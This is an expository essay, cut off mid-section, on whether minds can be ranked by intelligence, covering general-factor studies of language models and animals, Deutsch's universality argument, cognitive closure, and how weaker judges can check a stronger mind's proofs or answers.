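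Hernández-Orallo's test of continuing sequences, which measures difficulty in bits, depends less on the rater. A computer can generate each sequence from a hidden rule, so the tester knows the correct answer and can always choose a longer rule. There are about a billion possible 30-bit rules and about a billion billion 60-bit rules. A mind that regularly found 60-bit rules could hardly be trying them one at a time. People could check its answers even if they couldn't find the rules themselves.

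Bits have a true zero, but the spacing of the scale is still open to dispute, because a blind search for a 60-bit rule would take about a billion times as long as one for a 30-bit rule. Longer rules may also be hard in ways that have little to do with other problems, just as a scrambled code is hard to break without its key. Researchers would have to find out whether minds that can handle more bits are also better at designing experiments or running projects.

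## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale

Discussions of AI often assume that every mind has a place on one line, from less intelligent to more. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, is near the bottom, artificial general intelligence is at about the human level, and superintelligence is far above it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this the linear model and reject it. They point out that predictions of an "intelligence explosion" sometimes rely on it, because intelligence can't grow exponentially unless it is a single quantity.

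### Goals, environments and weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter did. There are many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. Anyone who wants a single number has to divide these into types of task, decide how much each type counts, and choose a formula for combining the scores. They argue that all these choices are arbitrary, and that if one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will always give a very different result.

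Chollet avoided part of this problem by using only human tasks, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider that choice anthropocentric. People can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of their plans would fail in the deep sea. It would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our skills in its environment, just as it would be unfair to call a self-driving car stupid because it can't play chess. Human tasks are arguably a reasonable choice when the question is whether machines will surpass humans, but using them still requires deciding how much weight to give music relative to mathematics.

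Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's account of "savant" systems, which far surpass people at some things and fall well short at others. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had been trained on more text than anyone could read but struggled with tasks like counting. To give a chatbot the human pattern of abilities, developers would have to weaken its best skills as well as improve its worst ones. Schneider therefore warns that people who expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent could be caught off guard.

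Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a mind a "strange intelligence" because it combines brilliance and ineptitude in ways unfamiliar to us. For example, changes to a picture too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which the programs responded consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which people don't take as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that usually go with such a score in a person.

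Schneider's examples are now old, but AI remains far above the human level in some tasks and below it in others. Models that have proved famous theorems still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

The blogger Scott Alexander answered an earlier form of the objection in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Critics had said that arguments about an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a Platonic essence. Alexander replied that the arguments need intelligence to exist only in the loose way that strength does. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and many other things. One word can stand for all these claims because they are nearly always true or false together.

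The word "stronger" is less useful for comparing Tyson with the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win at boxing and the other at lifting. Einstein was clearly smarter than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. He concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is, but accepts that it would be worthless if mental abilities were unrelated.

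Much of this is compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". The two sides disagree mainly about how strong the correlations will be in minds unlike ours.

### When the weights matter

An example with two abilities shows which comparisons depend on the weights. The last two columns give each mind's average score under different weights.

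| Mind | Reasoning | Memory | Equal weights | 80% reasoning, 20% memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 | 90 | 93 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| C | 90 | 30 | 60 | 78 |
| D | 50 | 80 | 65 | 56 |

A is better than B, C and D at both abilities, so it ranks above each of them under every weighting. Stretching either scale doesn't change this, because it preserves the order.

The order of C and D depends on the weights. C is ahead if reasoning counts for more than about 56 per cent, and D is ahead if it counts for less. The order also depends on the units. With equal weights, doubling all the reasoning scores puts C ahead of D by 105 to 90.

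Clear cases like A and B become rarer as the number of abilities grows, unless the abilities correlate. Suppose one person is ahead of another by one standard deviation in a general factor, and that ten abilities correlate with one another at about 0.5 because of that factor, roughly as human abilities do. The first person will be ahead in all ten only about 6 per cent of the time. With a lead of four standard deviations, this rises to 98 per cent. If the abilities did not correlate at all, each person would be ahead in all ten about once in a thousand comparisons. A large gap in a general factor therefore tends to put one person ahead in every ability, as with Einstein and the toddler, while a small gap can leave each person ahead in some, as with Einstein and Beethoven.

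### General factors in AI models

Researchers have looked for the same correlations in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge correlated positively for every pair of tests. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

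Later studies with other models and tests also found a strong general factor. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) used the factor they found to compare models from different developers on one scale. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the figures for that study. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contain two more analyses.

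| Study | Models | Tests | Variation associated with the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

In people, the share is about 40 to 50 per cent. But part of the difference comes from the tests. Benchmarks with hundreds of questions give more consistent scores than short human tests, which raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. None of their 12 tests covered spatial ability, so they also measured a narrower range of abilities than a good human battery does. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* attributes its own strong factor partly to a fault in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the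 same thing.

Another objection is that the factor merely reflects the scale of training. If developers train each new model on more text about every subject, each will score higher than the last in both history and mathematics, even if learning history does nothing for mathematics. A model trained only on mathematics would break the pattern. Krakauer adds that developers train their models on overlapping collections of text and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

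The evidence partly supports this objection. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Parameter count therefore accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in general ability, but it doesn't reflect the amount or quality of training data. Krakauer removed the effect of release date by comparing each model's scores with the straight-line trend over time for each benchmark. The first factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so the general improvement in newer models explains some of the correlation between benchmarks, but not most of it. This correction can't remove differences in scale between models released at the same time.

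Alexander could accept that scale is the cause. Age and health affect all of a person's muscles, which is one reason "strong" is a useful word. If more computation and data improve most abilities together, "smarter" is useful in the same way for models built in similar ways. It becomes less useful when developers improve some abilities separately.

Krakauer sees signs that this has begun. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length, it accounted for only 64 per cent. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

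Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. We can infer little about specialisation from that average, because when five tests contribute almost equally to a factor, what remains of each model's scores after subtraction must nearly cancel out. This forces the average correlation to about −0.25. But competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so models with the same general score can have different strengths.

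### Evidence from animals

Animals don't share a training recipe, so they offer a different test of whether abilities go together. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews two kinds of evidence. The first compares individuals of one species. Mice that learn mazes quickly also tend to do well at telling smells apart and learning to avoid danger, and a general factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in performance. This factor is related to working memory and attention, and doesn't merely reflect how anxious or active a mouse is. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) extended this work to pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*.

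The second kind of evidence compares whole species. One analysis of 62 primate species counted reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and extracting hidden food. A single factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. But studies that tested individual animals from several species on the same tasks found no such factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that noise in individual results, or the similarity of the species tested, may have hidden it.

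Critics doubt that these factors reveal an ability inside the animals. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* raises the more practical concern that animals may do consistently well because several tasks rely on something simple, such as learning by association. For ranking minds, the correlations matter more than their cause. A shared reliance on simple learning would still make one mouse better than another at many tasks, but it would be a poor reason to expect that mouse to do well at a different kind of task.

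### Young children and chimpanzees

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is a common model for the gap between a superintelligence and humans. In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) studied this gap early in life by giving 16 tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and understanding causes, including using a tool. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else intended or was looking at.

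The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special social skills, rather than simply more general intelligence. They think these skills appear early and let children take part in a culture and learn from it.

On these averages, no positive weighting puts the chimpanzees ahead, but the size of the children's lead depends on the weights. If the children led by 40 points on the social tasks and tied on the physical ones, their overall lead would be 20 points with equal weights, but only 4 points with a one-tenth weight on the social tasks.

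The study compared children who had not yet started school. An adult human can do far more with physical objects than a chimpanzee can, largely because of what other people have taught them. An advantage in one ability can therefore lead to advantages in many others, if it helps a mind acquire them. The results are also weak evidence against a general factor within either species. A later analysis of the same data found no clear general factor in the children, although one reliably appears in human intelligence tests. Burkart and colleagues point out that those tests don't usually include social tasks. Another team gave 99 chimpanzees most of the original study's tasks and did find a general factor.

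### One score from ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to combine abilities into a single score. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score is based on tests of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

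| Ability (maximum 10 each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

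GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 in every row and better in seven, so it ranks higher however the rows are weighted. The total is a less reliable measure of how much better it is, or how close it is to a person. It hides the score of zero for storing long-term memories, which means the model couldn't retain what it learned from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting the whole profile with the total.

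They also describe how developers cover such gaps by using one ability in place of another. For example, a model can keep a whole project in its working memory instead of learning about it, but this becomes expensive and eventually fails on work that takes weeks. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights for a similar reason. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed gets 9 points even if it can't remember anything new.

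The total also depends on the type of average used. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, recalculated the scores with a range of averages that penalise weaknesses more and more heavily. By Fourati's calculation, GPT-5 scores 58 and GPT-4 scores 27 with the ordinary average, but they score 24 and 7 when the whole range is combined. GPT-5's score is therefore about twice GPT-4's by the first method and more than three times GPT-4's by the second.

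The geometric mean, one of the averages in that range, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16. Replacing the zero with 1 per cent would have given about 39. This stricter average shows the gap in memory, but the result depends heavily on the value given to an ability the system lacks.

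The cap on each ability hides even more about minds above the human level. GPT-5 gets 10 points for mathematics, and a machine that could prove theorems no human can would also get 10. A score of 100 per cent could therefore belong to a system that just matches an educated adult or to a superintelligence.

Human categories may not be the right ones for AI. Ilić and Gignac expected their tests to form four groups based on the same theory, but that model failed. They found a general factor and one smaller group that combined reading with knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they need a list of what people can do because they want to compare AI with people. That justifies using the categories as a checklist, but not assuming that a system that passes one test in a category would probably pass the others.

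### What remains of the ranking

Without agreed weights, minds still have a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. One mind ranks above another if it is at least as good at everything on the list and better at something. GPT-5 ranks above GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but in the earlier example, neither mind C nor mind D ranks above the other.

Partial orders can be too strict, because one trivial exception prevents a ranking. A practical alternative is to ask which weights would reverse the result. Suppose a machine leads people by 50 points in 19 abilities and trails by 50 in one. It is ahead overall unless that one ability counts for at least half of the total. If a second machine leads by only 10 points in the 19 and trails by 100 in the other, a weight of about 9 per cent is enough to reverse the order. We can therefore call the first machine smarter than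 people without choosing exact weights, provided that we accept the units and averaging makes sense. Averaging makes less sense if the other abilities depend on the weak one, as they might depend on memory in a job that takes months.

A single number can also be useful within a population whose abilities are correlated, such as people taking an IQ test or AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It summarises many comparisons and helps predict results on tests that someone hasn't taken. But *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* stresses that a general factor describes the population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. A few test scores may not predict the other abilities of a mind built in a new way, so researchers would have to test those abilities directly before placing it above or below people. Chilson and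 Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep some weaknesses relative to humans for as long as its architecture differs from ours, so they think savant systems are much more likely than a machine that surpasses us at virtually everything.

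## Whether a smarter mind is only a faster one

A machine could surpass people at every mental task by thinking much as they do, only faster, in which case people could match it given enough time. Or it might have ideas that no person could reach or follow, however long they had. The British physicist David Deutsch argues that no mind could be smarter than people in this second way.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

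*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would get through a year of thinking in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on jobs that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster at the tasks people can do.

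Collective superintelligence is the easiest form to reduce to speed. A mind ten times as fast as a person can do ten people's jobs one after another, but ten people can't always match it. The fast mind finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time a person takes, while ten people searching at once may be only slightly quicker than one. A group can draw on varied knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could also vary its approach. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows that a quality superintelligence, and perhaps a speed one, might solve problems that a loosely organised collective can't.

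Science may show how little extra minds can add. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Another replied that earlier researchers had already made the easy discoveries. A single fast mind would avoid the problem of poor organisation, but the remaining discoveries would still be harder.

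Quality may also reduce to speed, but this is harder to settle. Turing showed in 1936 that a single simple machine following fixed rules can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper can follow the same rules, so a person could in principle compute anything a superintelligence can.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought the most important difference between a human mind and a smarter one would be something other than speed. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" kind that he found hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight.

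### Deutsch's argument from universality

Deutsch doesn't expect a fast dog to do so either, but he thinks people are different. He gives his reasons in Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, and they amount to the following argument:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that another computer can run.
2. Everything a mind does is computation, including love and mathematical insight. If an ability depends on a special part of the brain, an artificial part that sent the same signals would do the same job.
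3. People already have the program for creating explanations, and a mind either has this ability in full or lacks it.
4. People can add speed and memory by using whatever technology the other mind uses.

If all four premises are true, other minds can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and none can understand anything that people inherently cannot. Deutsch applies this conclusion to extraterrestrials as well as to AI.

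Among computers, universality has no degrees. A processor with no instruction for multiplying can still work out 317 × 46 by adding up forty-six 317s. A better processor gets 14,582 in one step, but it can't compute anything the first couldn't eventually. An adding machine isn't universal, and no amount of speed would let it play chess. Deutsch thinks a similar line separates people from animals. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his prediction that AI, too, will arrive in a "jump to universality" rather than by imitating people better and better.

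The argument is weakest where it moves from computing to explaining. A universal computer runs whatever program someone gives it, but a person facing a new problem has to come up with the explanation. A monkey with a very fast computer would not know how to use it to get more bananas. Deutsch therefore has to defend the claim about explanations separately. He told Patel that it is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong. His main defence is that anyone who calls a problem insoluble must explain why, as mathematicians can for propositions they have proved undecidable.

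Current AI also fits poorly with the apparent all-or-nothing line between minds that can explain things and minds that can't. It is hard to say that models can't explain anything when they have proved famous theorems, but they also fail at ordinary office work, so they don't seem to be full explainers either. Deutsch could credit the proofs to the models' designers. When Patel suggested a program that makes a fortune by trading, Deutsch replied that the valuable thing was its inventor's idea of how to search for trades. That reply is less convincing for a general model whose developers did not know how to prove the theorem.

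Deutsch's example of an ape raises another difficulty. He guesses that someone could rewire an ape's brain to run a human mind, and says this would create a person there. By the same reasoning, rewiring a human brain to run a superintelligence would create a superintelligence without teaching the original person anything. The human brain may therefore be universal even if the original person could never follow the new mind's thinking.

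### Six years for one second of chess

Something that people can do in principle may still be impossible for them in practice. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the chess computer of that name examined 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to follow one second of its search. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001) gives an average of 126 million positions a second for the longer searches in the computer's 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. At that rate, the person would need about 720 years to follow a three-minute search.

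Yet Deep Blue needed more than speed to win. In 1996, an earlier version searched 50 to 100 million positions a second and lost to Kasparov 4 to 2. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that strong players can look further ahead than a machine running at any conceivable speed if it searches every line to the same depth. Kasparov won by choosing better which lines to examine. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips and redesigned how the machine judged positions, and it won 3.5 to 2.5.

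In chess, speed and judgement can each make up for a lack of the other. Bostrom claims more broadly that his three forms of superintelligence, though directly good at different tasks, could all accomplish the same things indirectly, because each could eventually create the others.

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommends the field to philosophers, who are more familiar with the older question of what computers can do at all. If a method's steps double with each item added to a problem, it needs about a million steps for 20 items and about 10^30 for 100. At a billion steps a second, the larger problem would take about 40 trillion years. Making the machine a million times faster would let it handle only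 20 more items in the same time.

Now suppose another mind finds a method in which the number of steps is the square of the number of items. The problem with 100 items then takes 10,000 steps, which a person could work through in under three hours. A better method can therefore close a gap that no realistic increase in speed would. Still, a big enough gap in speed or memory acts like a difference in kind, because the slower mind will never finish.

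Deutsch accepts that some problems can't be solved within the age of the universe, but he separates limits of time and memory from limits on what a mind can compute. His defenders can add that the worst figures often apply only to exact answers, and a delivery driver, for example, doesn't need the shortest of all possible routes. Deutsch would probably answer the Deep Blue calculation by saying that people can use computers too. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

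This answer works well for getting results, since anyone can now run a strong chess program at home. But a program can give the best move without giving a reason that a person can follow. People might understand more if they joined themselves to machines so closely that the machine's search became part of their own thinking. That argument would be about what people could become, though, and most comparisons with superintelligence are about people as they are.

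### Problems, mysteries and closed questions

The philosopher Colin McGinn believes that human minds could never reach some answers, however fast they worked. He calls this cognitive closure, meaning that a mind's make-up permanently prevents it from grasping certain concepts or answers. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that the obstacle must lie in the mind itself. For example, our inability to observe what lies beyond the visible universe isn't cognitive closure, because no mind can observe it.

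McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He thinks there is a natural explanation, but that people can't find it because they understand things by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts combine. In his view, consciousness can't be understood this way. He also lists free will, the self and meaning as subjects closed to human understanding.

Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which they never will. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), he considers the existence of mysteries a truism of biology. The genes that let us grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our mental abilities to be limited for the same reason. Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get. A mind built differently from ours might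 easily solve what we find mysterious, just as we can solve that maze.

Chomsky also replies to Deutsch that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". For example, English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. Similarly, people could keep finding better explanations forever and still never reach some explanations.

But having a fixed structure doesn't always make a mind more limited than others. A universal computer has a fixed structure too, and it can compute anything that any other computer can. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, suggest that animals may resemble adding machines while people, with their tools and culture, resemble universal computers. Chomsky's truism shows that people are limited in some way, but not that another mind could go further.

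Another objection is that nobody can name a clear example of a closed question. Boudry and colleagues argue that to show consciousness is one, McGinn would have to know about consciousness, the human mind and why the two don't match, which is more than his own theory allows him to know. They quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning that by framing such a question, "you set in motion the very process that might well prove you wrong".

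They also imagine extraterrestrials who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have concluded that human brains, which evolved to deal with slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Our brains have hardly changed since then, but people came to understand curved space-time by developing mathematics and working together.

In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn answers that examples are bound to be hard to find, because giving one might require a question that people can't formulate. He suspects that even the question of how the mind "depends on" the brain is badly put, because it borrows a word from other subjects for a relation we have no concept of. The difficulty of formulating such questions explains why examples are missing, but it isn't evidence that closed questions exist. The history of science can't settle the matter either, because it includes only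 discoveries that people were able to make, even though many once seemed impossible to understand.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as understanding. Vlerick and Boudry point out that McGinn's evidence is mostly that people feel baffled, but a correct theory can still baffle the people who have it. Physicists predict the results of quantum experiments very accurately but struggle to picture what is happening. Mathematicians know that a four-dimensional cube has 32 edges, though they can't visualise it as they can an ordinary cube. People might likewise learn a superintelligence's theory and use it without finding it intuitive.

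Chomsky thinks science accepted this kind of compromise long ago. Newton considered it absurd that one body could act on another through empty space, but his equations worked. Scientists gradually stopped requiring the world itself to make sense to them and settled for theories they could understand.

Intuition still makes a practical difference. Boudry and colleagues describe how experts in quantum mechanics often know roughly what result to expect before they do the full calculation, while beginners can only trust the mathematics. A mind with good intuitions about things that we can only calculate would probably discover more. Boudry and colleagues expect human understanding to slow down rather than stop, with each advance taking more effort.

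### As we are to chimpanzees

Much of the appeal of quality superintelligence comes from comparing ourselves with other animals. According to Deutsch, the astrophysicist Martin Rees thinks that because people can understand quantum mechanics and apes can't, extraterrestrials might understand something that we can't. Deutsch told a Scientific American writer that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The magazine's *Is science infinite?* reports that Rees challenged Deutsch's optimism at a meeting on consciousness.

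The analogy assumes that a step like the one from chimpanzees to humans can happen again. Critics often treat language as a threshold that a species crosses only once. We can't tell a chimpanzee about quantum mechanics, but a superintelligence could tell us about its theories, and we could ask about the parts we didn't follow. Dennett makes the related point that an animal such as an ape isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question.

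*On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure* (2016) replies that animals can also be cognitively closed to things in ways that don't involve language, and that Dennett's objection doesn't affect this part of the analogy. Even if language was the decisive step for humans, knowing of one threshold doesn't show whether there are others. Deutsch's argument that there are no others depends on the premise that people can already explain everything, which is the claim in dispute.

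The analogy may also mislead people about what separates humans from chimpanzees. Young children did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks in Herrmann and colleagues' study, so culture probably accounts for much of the adult advantage. Bostrom argues that human brains matter more than membership of a large society, citing the abilities of isolated hunter-gatherer bands. *Superintelligence 5* includes the objection that even these bands inherit what many earlier generations learned. If a superintelligence's lead also consisted largely of accumulated knowledge, it could teach us some of it, because we can learn from language in a way chimpanzees can't.

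### Explaining anything to a willing learner

Some people who think superintelligence would only be better equipped than we are make the stronger claim that any expert can explain anything to a willing learner, given enough time. Ordinary teaching offers some support, since understanding an idea is often far easier than finding it. For example, teenagers now learn the calculus that Newton and Leibniz invented.

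Patel challenged Deutsch with a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy. People at this level can't reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that all except those with serious brain defects could, but that they might first have to learn much of an unfamiliar culture and would have to want to learn the subject. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it.

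Patel objected that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which is hard to explain by what people choose to learn. Deutsch replied that some unknown feature of the twins might lead different adults to treat them similarly. He admitted he was only showing that other explanations were possible.

People can always blame a failure to learn on too little time or motivation, so a fair test has to fix both in advance. Researchers could pay volunteers well to study a subject full time for five years with excellent teachers, then give them problems they hadn't seen. If volunteers who worked hard throughout had stopped improving long before they could solve the problems, that would count against the claim that a smarter mind is only a faster one. Success by every volunteer would be weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the teachers and learners would all be human.

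Some explanations may also be too long for a person to follow. Reading a proof of a trillion steps, at one step a second for eight hours a day, would take about 95,000 years, so a person could understand any page but never finish the proof. A good teacher could shorten it if it rested on a few main ideas, but some proofs may have no such summary. Defenders of the claim could reply that an idea nobody can explain to people isn't an intelligent one. That would make the claim true by definition, and we could no longer learn anything from it about other minds.

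### How to tell a difference in kind from a difference in speed

One test is to compare how long different tasks take. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that more speed shortens every task by the same factor, while better quality can suddenly make particular tasks much quicker. The following invented figures show the two patterns.

| Task | Person | Same mind, 100 times as fast | Mind with better ideas |
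|---|---|---|---|
| Checking accounts | 1 hour | 36 seconds | 1 hour |
| Planning a rail timetable | 100 hours | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Finding a difficult proof | Not found in 10,000 hours | Not found in 100 hours | 20 hours |

The person in the last row might still find the proof after 20,000 hours, so researchers could instead look at how much extra time helps. Suppose a machine solves 90 out of 100 problems in a day. If people solve 30 in one day, 50 in ten days and 70 in a hundred, they seem on course to match the machine in about a thousand days, which suggests a difference in speed. If they solve 30, 34 and 35 over the same periods, extra time hardly helps. They should have notes and computers throughout, so that they don't fail merely for lack of memory.

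Researchers could then teach people the machine's solutions and set new problems of the same type. Anyone who succeeds was only missing an idea, which they could learn once someone else had found it. The best evidence for a difference in kind would be people who could check every step of the solutions but still couldn't solve a new problem after years of good teaching.

Researchers can also run the comparison in the other direction by slowing a machine to human speed. If the machine loses its lead, the lead came from speed. If it stays ahead, it has some other advantage, as Kasparov did in 1996 when he beat a machine that examined far more positions than he could. But human speed is hard to define for a machine. In chess it can be measured in positions examined, but nobody knows how to count the steps in ordinary thinking.

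## How a weaker mind can recognise a stronger one

Comparing people with a slowed-down machine is informative only if people can tell which of the machine's answers are right. A sceptic can argue that they can't, because judging an answer requires seeing why it is right, and seeing that requires the ability to produce it. On this view, nobody can recognise a mind far above their own.

A person can sometimes judge an answer without being able to produce it. Suppose someone wants the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051. Trying the primes in order takes a while, because the smaller of the two, 83, is the twenty-third prime. But once somebody suggests 83 and 97, one multiplication confirms the answer.

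Finding a number's two prime factors takes more work than checking them, and the difference grows with the size of the number. If the product has 600 digits and each prime has 300, there are more than 10^296 smaller primes to try. Faster methods exist, but a judge doesn't need them to check the answer. Multiplying the two primes by hand takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or 25 hours at one a second, plus the additions. The judge then knows the answer is right without knowing how anyone found it.

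Factoring might be a special case. The P versus NP question is whether checking is ever fundamentally easier than finding, and it is still open. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the set whose solutions it can check that quickly. If the two sets are the same, every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find, in this technical sense. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a similar statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says researchers have considered the VP versus VNP problem a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

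The reply to the sceptic doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. Even if a fast way to factor exists, someone who doesn't know it can still check the answer by multiplying, and so recognise a mind that factors numbers they can't.

### What a weaker judge can check

How much a judge can recognise depends on the subject.

| Type of work | How a weaker judge can check it | What the judge may miss |
|---|---|---|
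| Formal proof | Run a program that checks every step | The formal statement may not mean what people think |
| Contest | Apply the rules to see who won | Abilities that the contest doesn't require |
| Prediction | Wait and see | Luck, if there are few predictions |
| Working device | Use it | Faults that appear rarely or late |
| Strategy or ethics | Weigh the arguments and the adviser's record elsewhere | Whether the advice was right |

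Contests give the clearest evidence of how far ahead one mind is of another, because ratings such as Elo can rank players even when no person understands their moves. The devices a mind builds are almost as convincing. A passenger who knows no aerodynamics can tell that a plane flies, but not whether its wing will crack in ten years.

Comparing advisers by their predictions can take a long time. If one adviser is right 70 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, it takes roughly 180 predictions from each to tell them apart with the usual statistical confidence. Weather forecasters can easily make that many, but an adviser who helps with one major strategic decision a year would need almost two centuries.

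Strategy is also hard to judge because history happens only once. A government that follows a machine's advice and wins a war might have won anyway. In ethics, there may be no event that would show an answer to be right. If a mind recommends something that nearly everyone finds wrong, its moral judgement might be much better than ours or much worse.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics in late 2026 provides the best evidence that people can recognise work they couldn't have produced. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The conjecture held that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. A continuous match pairs each point of one space with a point of the other, with no tearing in either direction.

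Smoothness is a stricter requirement than continuity. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates this with y = x³. The function and its inverse, the cube root, are both continuous, but the graph of the cube root is vertical at zero, so the inverse isn't smooth there. An "exotic" sphere can be matched continuously with the ordinary one, but no such match is smooth, and a single exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture.

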